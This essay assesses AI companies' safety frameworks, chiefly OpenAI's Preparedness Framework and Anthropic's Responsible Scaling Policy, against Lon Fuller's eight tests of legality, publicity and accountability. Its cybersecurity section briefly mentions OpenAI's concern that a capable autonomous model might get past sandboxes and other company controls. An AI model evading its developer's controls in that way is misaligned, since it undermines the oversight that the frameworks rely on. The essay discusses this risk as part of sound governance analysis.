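# Rule-of-law tests applied to the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies

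## What safety frameworks say, and the eight tests of legality

A safety framework is a document that sets out how a company building advanced AI models will handle catastrophic risks from them. The company describes levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, in areas such as breaking into computer systems. It promises that once a model reaches a threshold, it will add safeguards, delay the model's release or stop developing it. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users, or guarding its weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

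The company that writes a safety framework is also bound by it, and is the first to judge whether anyone has broken it. Legal philosophers have long worked on a related problem, how to tell government by rules from government by discretion. The best-known tests are the eight that the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Fuller had states in mind, but his tests also help to distinguish the promises in a safety framework that constrain a company from those that leave it free to do as it likes.

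### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind dates version 1.0 of its framework to 17 May 2024.

Later that May, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul, and four more have since joined. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index of such frameworks, the signatories agreed to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. The commitments are voluntary, but since January 2026 a California statute known as SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

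Twelve companies have a framework, by the latest dated count. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also gives twelve, as does its March 2026 revision. METR's index shows six signatories of the Seoul commitments as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR also excludes from the twelve IBM, which has summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which has published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

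The twelve documents differ a good deal. All of them describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the text, according to METR. Eleven cover protecting the weights. Only nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Cohere's framework is mostly about harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's address mass-casualty scenarios. OpenAI has published two versions of its framework and Google DeepMind four, while METR's *Published company policies* lists nine for Anthropic, including a comprehensive rewrite from February 2026.

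### One row of OpenAI's framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about a forthcoming model, the company was still applying the April 2025 cybersecurity threshold in nearly the same words.

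The framework covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the ability to the harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", which means that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate, or inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

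A table then sets two thresholds for each category, High and Critical, and lists the harm OpenAI fears at each and the steps it will take. In general, a High capability significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability opens a new route with no ready precedent.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High when it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with reasonable defences), or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" (flaws of practical use to an attacker) automatically. The supply of skilled labour limits how many attacks anyone can mount today, and a model that supplies that labour could shift the balance from defence to offence. OpenAI is also concerned that a model with these capabilities that can act on its own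 for long periods might get past the company's technical controls, such as sandboxes (closed test environments), and so damage OpenAI's ability to keep track of every other risk.

Four things follow when a model reaches High:

- OpenAI must protect the model with security controls that meet its High standard. An appendix lists them, and they include multi-factor authentication, staff on call around the clock to respond to incidents, and regular audits by outside firms.
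- Before external release, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse. Its examples are refusals, monitoring of usage and limits on who gets access.
- Before large-scale use inside the company, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment, the case where the model itself takes harmful actions that nobody asked for.
- OpenAI undertakes to contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence.

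The appendix describes the security controls as required practices. Its lists of safeguards against misuse and misalignment are only examples, and OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as a checklist for any given launch.

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two descriptions. In the first, a model equipped with tools can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. In the second, the model can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI says it fears that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

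If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits in one line of the table to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires sufficient safeguards during a Critical model's development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The April 2025 document contains no Critical standard, since the appendix stops at High. OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

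### Who measures, who recommends and who decides

Someone has to establish that a model has reached a threshold, and the framework divides that work among several bodies inside OpenAI.

Before a release, OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on every model that the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the staff test a version that hardly ever refuses for safety reasons, with the best supporting software available. Even so, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. When the automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI uses "deep dives", which can be attack exercises by human experts, laboratory studies, or evaluations by outside organisations. The automated results go into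 a Capabilities Report.

That report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. It considers the test scores but also uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes things like how far it trusts the tests.

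If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, maps each way the severe harm could occur to the safeguards that address it. It includes evidence of how well those safeguards work and an estimate of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or narrower conditions of release.

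The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The framework defines leadership as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The framework states, "for the avoidance of doubt", that leadership can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group also recommends changes to the framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them.

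The board of directors oversees the CEO. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. No outside body has a formal role in the decision, though OpenAI says it will bring in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and good ones are available.

OpenAI's leadership may also adjust the company's safeguard requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

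### King Rex and the eight tests

So a framework has many of the parts of a small legal system, with written rules, a procedure for finding facts, an official who decides and a body that can overrule the official. Fuller asked what such a system needs before anyone can properly call the result law. He approached the question through a fable about a king who wants to be a great lawgiver and fails.

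King Rex begins his reign by repealing every existing law. He wants to write a new code but has no talent for writing general rules, so he decides disputes one at a time. After hundreds of judgments, nobody can find a pattern in them. He takes lessons and drafts a code, but he is unsure of it and keeps it a state secret. When his subjects object, he proposes to settle each year's disputes at the start of the next year, with the benefit of hindsight. They tell him that they need to know the rules beforehand. Rex then publishes a code that neither laymen nor lawyers can understand. Experts clarify the language, which reveals that every provision contradicts another.

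By now Rex has lost patience. His next version has no contradictions, but it is full of commands that nobody can obey. Anyone he summons must appear before the throne within ten seconds, and sneezing in his presence is a crime. He relents and has the code redrafted, but events have overtaken it by then, and amendments come out daily. Once the text is stable, Rex goes back to judging cases himself, and his judgments bear no visible relation to the code. He dies soon afterwards, disillusioned with his subjects.

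Each of the king's failures corresponds to a test that a working system of rules has to pass:

- Generality: whoever decides must act on rules that cover whole classes of cases, as a library does when it charges every late borrower the same daily fine instead of letting the clerk name a sum.
- Publicity: the people whom a rule concerns must be able to find out what it is, and drivers cannot keep to a speed limit that the council has adopted but never put on a sign.
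- Prospectivity: a rule must exist before the conduct it governs, so a teacher who announces after the exam that spelling counted for half the marks fails the test.
- Clarity: readers must be able to tell from the wording what they have to do, which tenants can manage with "no music after 11 p.m." and cannot with "no unsuitable behaviour".
- Consistency: one rule must not demand what another forbids, as happens when the fire notice on a door tells staff to leave it unlocked and the security notice tells them to lock it.
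- Possibility of compliance: a rule must ask only for what people are able to do, unlike an employer's demand for a certificate that no office issues.
- Stability: rules must stay put long enough for people to plan around them, and a bus timetable that changes every morning is of little use to a commuter.
- Congruence: the people who apply a rule must do what its published wording says, which a referee does not do if he enforces the offside rule against the visiting team alone.

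Fuller thought that a system that totally fails any one of the eight tests does not deserve to be called a legal system. Short of that, he treated the tests as matters of degree and saw that they can conflict. Rex's troubles with amendments started when he tried to fix the impossible commands, and a legislator who rewrites a vague rule to make it clearer also makes the law less stable. A low mark on one test may therefore result from improving the mark on another, and deciding whether the trade-off was worthwhile takes some judgement.

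The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's list in "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977) includes five of Fuller's eight tests: generality, publicity, prospectivity, clarity and stability. It has no separate entries for consistency or possibility, and it secures something like congruence through institutions such as independent courts, fair hearings and limits on police discretion.

### What "formal" means

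All eight tests are formal. They assess whether people can use a rule to guide their actions and whether somebody else can check afterwards that they followed it. They don't assess whether the rule is wise, fair or strict enough, which is a substantive question. A library that fined late borrowers a thousand pounds a day could pass all eight if it posted the rule in advance and borrowers could return their books on time. Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which a knife needs to work well whatever its holder means to cut.

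The formal tests also don't assess the substance of a safety framework. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Someone might reasonably object that hundreds should be enough, or that development should halt at High and not only at Critical. These may well be the most important objections to the document, but they concern its substance. A company could announce that it will release every model it builds, whatever the model can do, and keep its word for years. That policy would do well on the formal tests but protect nobody. Another company might promise to stop at the first sign of danger, in terms so vague that no one could tell whether that point had come. Its promise would sound much stricter but might constrain it no more than the first company's did.

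Good marks on the eight tests are therefore no evidence that a company's models are safe. Experts disagree about how dangerous the models are and how much caution is enough, and an outsider can seldom settle such questions. The tests help with narrower questions: whether a rule was public, whether it came before the case, and whether the company then followed it. An outsider can often answer these from the text, its earlier versions and the public record.

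Employees need to know from a framework's rules what to do when the test results come in, and outsiders need to be able to tell whether the company did it. The cybersecurity row only partly meets these needs. Under it, a Critical finding clearly halts development until a standard exists, but the finding itself depends on how the Safety Advisory Group interprets phrases like "many hardened real-world critical systems", and then on the CEO, who may disagree with the group.

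## Can tests made for law be applied to rules a company writes for itself?

Fuller wrote his eight tests for legislators, who make rules for other people and have courts and police to back them up. An AI company has no courts or police, and its safety framework consists mainly of rules for itself. The case for applying the tests anyway runs as follows:

1. A company that publishes a safety framework claims to govern its own conduct by rules.
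2. People outside the company have reason to rely on that claim.
3. A rule can guide conduct, and outsiders can check conduct against it, only so far as it meets the eight tests.
4. So anyone who wants to know how far a framework lives up to the company's claim should apply the eight tests to it.

The companies plainly claim in these documents to govern themselves by rules. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds, requires certain practices and commits the company to halting development in a stated case. If a company instead described its framework as a record of its current thinking, the eight tests would not apply, but it could no longer offer the framework to anyone as an assurance.

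A legislator deciding whether to regulate AI, a business choosing a supplier and an engineer choosing an employer may all rely on a published framework. The argument doesn't depend on how many of them do, because companies publish these documents for such people to read and can expect some to act on them. A company's habits can also create expectations. The blogger DBx (2021) quotes Fuller's view that a government must respect the justified expectations it has created by its conduct in matters that no announced rule covers. If a company let outside experts test every major model for three years without promising to, it would owe people some notice before it stopped.

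Raz's argument links rules to the eight tests. In a passage quoted in *Faces of the Rule of Law* (Waldron, 2023), he reasoned that law achieves its direct purposes when people take note of it and guide themselves accordingly. Law must therefore be able to guide behaviour, and it does this better the more fully it meets rule-of-law standards. This reasoning does not depend on a state having issued the rule, since staff cannot follow contradictory instructions, whoever wrote them.

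King Rex's subjects needed to know the rules both to obey them and to predict what Rex would do. With a company's safety framework, these needs belong to different people, because employees follow the rules and outsiders check the company's conduct. Outsiders can't check that conduct against a rule they have never seen, even though a secret rule could guide employees perfectly well.

### Frameworks are not law

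Writers on the rule of law have mostly had governments in mind. Krygier observes in *Rule of Law (and Rechtsstaat)* that every version of the idea concerns law and the exercise of power, "particularly public power". Unlike governments, AI companies cannot imprison people or take their property, so standards meant for statutes may seem the wrong ones for grading a company's policy document.

Fuller defined law more broadly than this objection allows. He called it "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules", a definition quoted on his estate's website that mentions neither states nor courts. In *Human Interaction and the Law* (1969), he expressly included the "miniature legal systems" of labour unions, professional associations, clubs, churches and universities. He wrote that these systems deal with members' duties and entitlements, and that people notice them most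 when an association puts a member on trial and may expel him.

In the same year, the American sociologist Philip Selznick applied the idea to the workplace in *Law, Society, and Industrial Justice* (1969). Selznick saw legality as mainly a way to reduce arbitrary power, and argued that an employer who disciplines and dismisses people in a sense governs them. Many workplaces already had something like due process, through written personnel rules, union contracts and grievance hearings before an arbitrator.

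Nicolas Suzor, an Australian legal scholar, did the same for online platforms. In a draft of *Digital constitutionalism* (Suzor 2016), an article published in *Social Media + Society* in 2018, he examined the terms of service of the fifteen largest English-language social media platforms. He looked at limits on the company's power, transparency, and procedures for suspending and closing accounts, changing the rules and settling disputes. The platforms did badly. All fifteen kept broad discretion, and most reserved the right to close an account at any time, for any reason or none. All could change their terms unilaterally, and only about half accepted any responsibility for telling users when they did. More than half had adopted plainer English. But when Facebook rewrote its terms in a more readable style, the new termination clause still left the company in almost complete control, and Suzor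 judged the change mainly cosmetic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) likewise counts protection against abuses of private power among the purposes of legal institutions. These precedents show that the tests can be useful outside the state, but they don't match a safety framework exactly. Club members, employees and platform users are subject to the rules, and legality protects them from whoever applies those rules. OpenAI's framework governs OpenAI rather than the public, and the public benefits if OpenAI keeps to it.

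In another respect the public is worse placed than Suzor's users, whose legal position is roughly that they can leave if they don't like the terms. If criminals use an AI model to disable a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have dealt with the model's developer, and it had no chance to refuse the risk. This is much the kind of arbitrary power that worried Selznick, even though the hospital has not joined an organization or signed a contract.

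Fuller's own work contains a more awkward objection. He distinguished law from managerial direction, in which a superior gives instructions to get something done. *Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Kenneth Winston's view that laws give citizens a baseline from which to pursue their own ends, whereas a manager's detailed regulations serve objectives set by a superior. In the revised edition of *The Morality of Law*, Fuller concluded that five of the eight tests suit management as well as law. A manager who wants results must make his instructions known, clear, consistent, possible to carry out and reasonably stable.

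Generality, congruence and prospectivity are different because they do not constrain a manager. He may find general orders convenient, but his staff have no complaint if he tells them to make an exception, so he is not bound to issue general orders or to follow the ones he has issued. Prospectivity does not come up, because a manager has no reason to order people to do something in the past.

A safety framework is partly a managerial document, because the CEO uses it to direct staff. If it were only that, nobody could object when the CEO made an exception for one model or moved a threshold after seeing the scores. But once a company has told the public how it will treat dangerous models, outsiders have grounds to complain about an exception that staff would have to accept. Generality, prospectivity and congruence are therefore the tests that best separate a public commitment from an internal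 instruction.

### The author and the subject are the same

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign is not subject to the laws he makes. In a passage that Waldron quotes, Hobbes reasoned that the sovereign can free himself from any law that troubles him by repealing it, and since "he is free, that can be free when he will", he was free all along. Hobbes then concluded that someone who owes an obligation only to himself has no obligation.

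This applies to safety frameworks too. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to adopt changes to the company's framework, so it can remove any duty the framework contains. Suzor describes a similar case. In 2009, after a backlash over its terms of service, Facebook let users vote on proposed changes and promised to treat a result as binding if more than 30% of active users took part. By the end of 2012, it had withdrawn that promise and made controversial changes to its privacy policy. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 88% were against, but they made up less than 1% of registered users, so Facebook could drop the rule without breaking it.

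Hobbes's argument is weaker against an organisation that divides its work among different people, as OpenAI does among its testers, its Safety Advisory Group and the executives who decide on a release. An engineer whose job is to test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests can't excuse herself from that duty, because she didn't create it and has no power to repeal it.

Answering the objection depends on giving different people the power to change a rule and the power to apply it. Having more than one person in charge isn't enough, since Hobbes allowed that the sovereign might be an assembly. Waldron treats dividing these powers as a problem of constitutional design, in which the framers must find a way to make the source of law subject to law. OpenAI has only partly solved it, because its leadership applies the framework, amends it and appoints the advisory group. The board is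 the only internal body that can overrule leadership.

Waldron also separates three demands made in the name of the rule of law: that officials submit to legal constraint, that lawmakers produce rules of the kind Fuller described, and that ordinary people obey. In a state, these demands fall largely on different people. In an AI company, they can all fall on the same few executives, who write the framework, interpret it and must obey it. Critics therefore need to specify which job the executives did badly. If executives release a dangerous model because a vague threshold permits it, they have drafted the threshold badly but have not broken it.

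Another reply to Hobbes is based on public reliance. His conclusion concerns a person who has obligations *only* to himself, such as someone who privately resolves to quit smoking and then changes his mind. If he had promised a friend he would quit, only the friend could release him from the promise. A published framework falls between these two cases. The company addresses it to outsiders and invites them to rely on it, but all twelve companies also describe how they will update their frameworks, so nobody can expect a particular version to last forever. Outsiders can still reasonably expect the company to follow the current version until it announces another.

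SB 53 makes large developers less like Hobbes's sovereign, because it legally requires them to follow the frameworks they publish. But they still write those frameworks, and the power to amend them remains the weakest point of a self-imposed rule.

### Good form is compatible with bad content

When the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart reviewed *The Morality of Law* in 1965, he rejected Fuller's claim that the eight tests make up an "internal morality" of law. According to Harmon, Hart regarded them as rules of efficiency that help a lawmaker draft well, whatever the law's purpose. A poisoner also has rules for doing the job well, but it would be odd to call them the internal morality of poisoning. Raz makes much the same point with his comparison to a sharp knife, and Waldron mentions apartheid as an example of oppressive law that might satisfy Fuller's requirements.

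The same goes for a safety framework with capability thresholds so high that no model would reach one before a catastrophe had happened. The company could follow the framework faithfully until then.

Fuller accepted much of this. In a passage that Harmon reproduces, he wrote that legal morality can be neutral "over a wide range of ethical issues", but not about human beings. He thought that judging people by secret or retroactive laws, or ordering them to do the impossible, shows indifference to their power to choose for themselves. He also speculated that lawmakers who follow the eight principles are more likely to make just laws, though Waldron reports that many doubt this.

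Fuller's argument from human dignity does not carry over well to safety frameworks. If OpenAI loosened a threshold after seeing a model's scores, it would be judging itself by a retroactive rule, which would hardly harm its own dignity. Any affront would be to the people it had invited to rely on the old threshold.

But the argument for applying Fuller's eight tests to companies treats them as conditions that a rule must meet to guide conduct and let others check it. Hart, who thought of the tests as principles of efficient rule-making, could have accepted that much, so the argument doesn't need Fuller to be right about morality.

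High marks for legality could make a weak policy look respectable, especially to readers who take "passes the rule-of-law tests" to mean "safe". The remedy is to judge the content separately, as Stelling and colleagues did when they graded the twelve frameworks. But the two judgements depend on each other. A grader can't tell how strict a threshold is if its wording is too vague to apply, and a strict rule deserves a high grade for content only if the company follows it.

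Raz later gave up the view that the rule of law does not depend on a government's aims. *Lost Virtue* (2018), a post on the blog Double Aspect, quotes his new conclusion that the rule of law tends to secure government "with the manifest intention of serving the interests of the governed". Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, describes the government in this account as a custodian.

It is hard to see how an AI company could qualify as such a custodian. Its executives have to consider investors' interests, and Raz warned officials against confusing the powers of a government with those of a private owner. His earlier, formal account is much easier to apply to a company, but doing well on formal tests doesn't show whose interests a framework serves.

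### A fast-moving technology needs discretion

People who build AI models might accept everything so far and still object that rules can't keep up with their work. A company that committed in 2023 to a fixed list of tests could be checking very capable models for the wrong dangers three years later. On this view, the "holistic judgment" of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a strength because it lets people who understand the latest evidence act on it.

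Legal theorists have long had a similar argument about government. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek wanted government to act only under rules fixed and announced beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this tradition with that of administrative lawyers such as Kenneth Culp Davis, who in 1969 called it "extravagant" and "absurd" to think that official discretion is inherently arbitrary. Some ancient Greek thinkers took a middle position. They held that general rules could not handle certain very difficult cases, which needed a judge's insight, but that departures from the rules should be rare.

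In *The Morality of Law*, Fuller called legality a practical art and wrote of an "aspiration toward perfection in legality." Most of his eight tests call for skill, and a lawmaker can do better or worse at them, with no definite point at which he has done his duty. Publicity comes closest to a strict duty, because a constitution can require that a statute appear in print before it takes effect.

Fuller's point that the tests can conflict also applies to safety frameworks, which offer many examples. A fixed score on a named benchmark makes a very clear threshold but an unstable one, since the company will have to replace it as soon as the benchmark becomes too easy for models. A phrase such as "significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm" can stay in place for years because it is loose.

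But this reply can excuse too much. If a company may explain every defect as a trade-off, its framework can never fail the tests. A company that appeals to a trade-off should be able to name the test on which the trade-off helped it do better. If it has made a threshold vaguer and also changes it every few months, it has lost both clarity and stability, so it has to name a gain on some other test.

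According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists think that whether discretion is compatible with the rule of law depends on how the law frames and authorises it. Raz's later work similarly holds, in Jotwell's summary, that even an official with discretion must act on certain reasons and avoid others.

A safety framework could allow leadership to set aside a test score on evidence that the test is faulty, forbid leadership to do so because a launch date is close, and require it to publish its reasons in either case. OpenAI's clause on rivals that release dangerous models roughly follows this pattern, since it specifies the event that triggers the discretion, sets conditions and requires a public acknowledgement. The advisory group's power to weigh all the available evidence has far fewer limits.

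The speed of AI development is in some ways a reason to set rules early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Aristotle's observation that lawmakers deliberate for a long time, whereas courts decide at short notice. Executives with a finished model and a competitor close behind may also have to decide at short notice, and that is a poor time to start working out how much risk is acceptable.

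### What accountability adds

The eight tests cover the rules and how the rule-maker applies them, but not whether anyone independent can hear a complaint. Waldron adds to Fuller's list the requirement that tribunals enforce the rules and follow due process, which he had argued for earlier in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*. An AI company has no such tribunal for its framework, but it may still have to answer to someone.

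Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist.

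Giving an account usually has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and, if something went wrong, why. The forum then questions the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum judges the conduct, and may approve or condemn it.

The actor may face consequences, ranging from a fine to a career ended by bad publicity. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for instance, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens still includes the possibility of consequences in his definition of accountability, because without it the actor is only volunteering information.

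A voluntary framework can create accountability in Bovens's sense, because he allows the obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation chooses to undergo an audit. But the actor must feel obliged to come forward, and it must address a specific forum. Transparency may give a forum the information it needs, but it is not enough for accountability, because publishing something does not guarantee that any particular body will examine it.

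By this definition, OpenAI's leadership is accountable to the company's board, which can question and overrule it. Members of the public, including journalists and researchers, can read what OpenAI publishes, ask about it and criticise it, but nothing in the framework entitles them to an answer.

A forum also needs a rule it can use, and the eight tests help assess whether it has one. The table below restates each test for self-imposed rules and gives the stage of accountability that breaks down first when a company fails it. The table treats consequences as a fourth stage.

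| Test | What it requires of a company that writes its own rule | Stage that fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | The company gives every model with the same dangerous capability the same treatment. | Questioning: outsiders have no common standard from which to ask why one model got easier terms. |
| Publicity | Outsiders can read the rule and the facts they need to apply it, such as test results. | Informing: the forum doesn't learn what the company owed or what it did. |
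| Prospectivity | The company fixes the threshold and the duty before it knows how the model in question has scored. | Judging: the company can choose a standard that its conduct already meets. |
| Clarity | Informed readers with the same evidence would mostly agree on whether a duty has begun. | Judging: the forum can't establish a breach, because the company's reading is as good as any other. |
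| Consistency | The company's documents don't impose conflicting duties, or they state which duty prevails. | Questioning: the company can answer from whichever document suits it. |
| Possibility of compliance | The company is able to do what it promises, even if its rivals do nothing similar. | Consequences: the forum finds a breach but can't fairly penalise it. |
| Stability | The rule lasts long enough for outsiders to learn it and compare it with the company's conduct. | Judging: the company has replaced the rule before anyone can assess its conduct under it. |
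| Congruence | The company does what the published rule requires, and admits it when it has not. | Consequences: the company departs from the rule at no cost. |

Many failures damage more than one stage. A vague rule, for example, makes questioning harder as well as judging, because the company can answer at length without committing to anything.

Congruence differs from the other tests because a breach is not in itself a failure of accountability, just as a burglary is not in itself a failure of the courts. If a company breaks its own rule, admits it, answers questions and faces some consequence, accountability has worked. Accountability has failed if the company faces no consequence, and it has failed earlier, at the stage of informing, if the company conceals the breach.

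A failure at an early stage can also hide a later one. If a company withholds its test results, outsiders can't find out whether its models crossed a threshold, so the company may appear to meet the congruence test even if it broke its own rules.

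## Publicity: what is published, and what is withheld

King Rex kept his first code a state secret. AI companies have avoided that mistake, since a secret safety framework would not reassure outsiders. But to check a company's conduct, outsiders also need a record of how the company applied its rules to a particular model, notice of any changes to the rules, and the reasons for its decisions. Companies publish their rules fairly fully, but they publish this other information much less reliably.

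Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, commits the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Both versions of OpenAI's framework are online, but OpenAI withholds some of the detail. Its framework does not list the test scores that count as signs of High or Critical, and the sample scorecard in the December 2023 version shows the letter X in place of percentages.

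OpenAI's commitments on publication are looser. For "major deployments", it promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasoning for the release. If the model is beyond the High threshold, it will also publish information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this where it considers this necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property. It sets no deadline for publication and does not promise to tell readers when it has left something out.

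OpenAI can still disclose risks under these terms, as it did in August 2026 when it said that its coming model Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But the company's commitments were unclear even to one former employee, who told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

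### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for the safety document that comes with a model. Tulsee Doshi, who headed product development for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch in early April that Google considered the release experimental. She said Google had tested the model for safety and would publish a card once the model was generally available.

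The first card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was short and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, so readers could not tell from it whether the model had come near a capability threshold. Google published fuller results at the end of the month.

In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. Google told Time that it was keeping its commitments.

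The parliamentarians' charge is hard to prove from the wording of the Seoul commitments, which ask for public transparency about how a company carries them out but set no date and make exceptions for information that is risky to release or commercially sensitive. The letter is much stronger as a complaint about publicity. For three weeks people used a model whose safety record they could not read, because Google called it experimental. If the company can postpone publishing the record by choosing a label, outsiders can't question the release until it is too late to affect it.

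### What OpenAI left out of its change log

In December 2023, OpenAI promised to test its models in the "worst known case". It would evaluate both ordinary versions with well-designed prompts and versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow set of examples, and an attacker could use it to make a model better at, say, planning a cyberattack. OpenAI also said it would repeat the tests whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled.

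The April 2025 version contains neither promise. OpenAI now relies on testing a version of a model that rarely refuses requests, and mentions fine-tuning in this context only as an example of what it might do before releasing a model's weights.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the difference at once. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). He added that he was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, and that it had not strictly been required to.

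"Quietly" is a fair description, because OpenAI's log of twelve changes, attached to the new version, doesn't mention fine-tuned models or the doubling of computing power. The nearest entry covers the methods OpenAI uses to bring out a model's full abilities, and OpenAI describes it as providing "more detail". A reader who relied on the log would think the testing rules had only become more detailed.

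The log also omits a change to outside testing. In 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations and safeguards, at intervals set by its Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 text leaves outside testing largely to OpenAI's discretion.

In OpenAI's defence, it introduced the list as "key changes", not as a complete record, and included some unwelcome news, such as its decision to give safety drills a lower priority. The practical loss may also be small, because a version that rarely refuses may itself need extra training, and the 2025 framework treats letting customers fine-tune an existing model as a change that can require new reports. These points bear on whether the new testing rule is adequate, but they don't excuse leaving the change out of the log. OpenAI could easily have avoided the problem by publishing a marked-up comparison of the two texts.

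Anthropic accepts a stricter duty, to record in its change log how each version of its policy differs from the last. In the May 2025 entry, it disclosed that it had narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 security must stop. (ASL-3 is a set of protections that Anthropic first applied that month.) But when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, it only described the update in the log as a comprehensive rewrite and linked to an explanation elsewhere. The entry for the much smaller July 2026 update has five numbered paragraphs.

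### Anthropic's rules on redaction and outside review

Since that rewrite, Anthropic has had to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must present the evidence about Anthropic's models' abilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. This duty to give reasons is broader than OpenAI's, which applies to particular releases.

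Under its policy, Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons that "include but are not limited to" legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Intellectual property extends to "confidential business information". Anthropic says it will aim to keep redactions to a minimum.

Version 3.4 added a requirement that Anthropic disclose that each redaction exists. Anthropic will also try to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many of these will be "very high-level". The same update reduced access inside the company. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read the full report. Now Anthropic must show it to at least 200 employees and may give the rest a lightly redacted version.

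| Reader | What Anthropic's policy lets them see |
|---|---|
| The public | A redacted report, with notice of each redaction |
| Staff with regular clearance | A report with minimal redactions |
| At least 200 employees | The full report |
| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report, staff feedback on it and the executives' decisions |
| An outside reviewer, when there is a review | The report or sections of it, redacted only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require |

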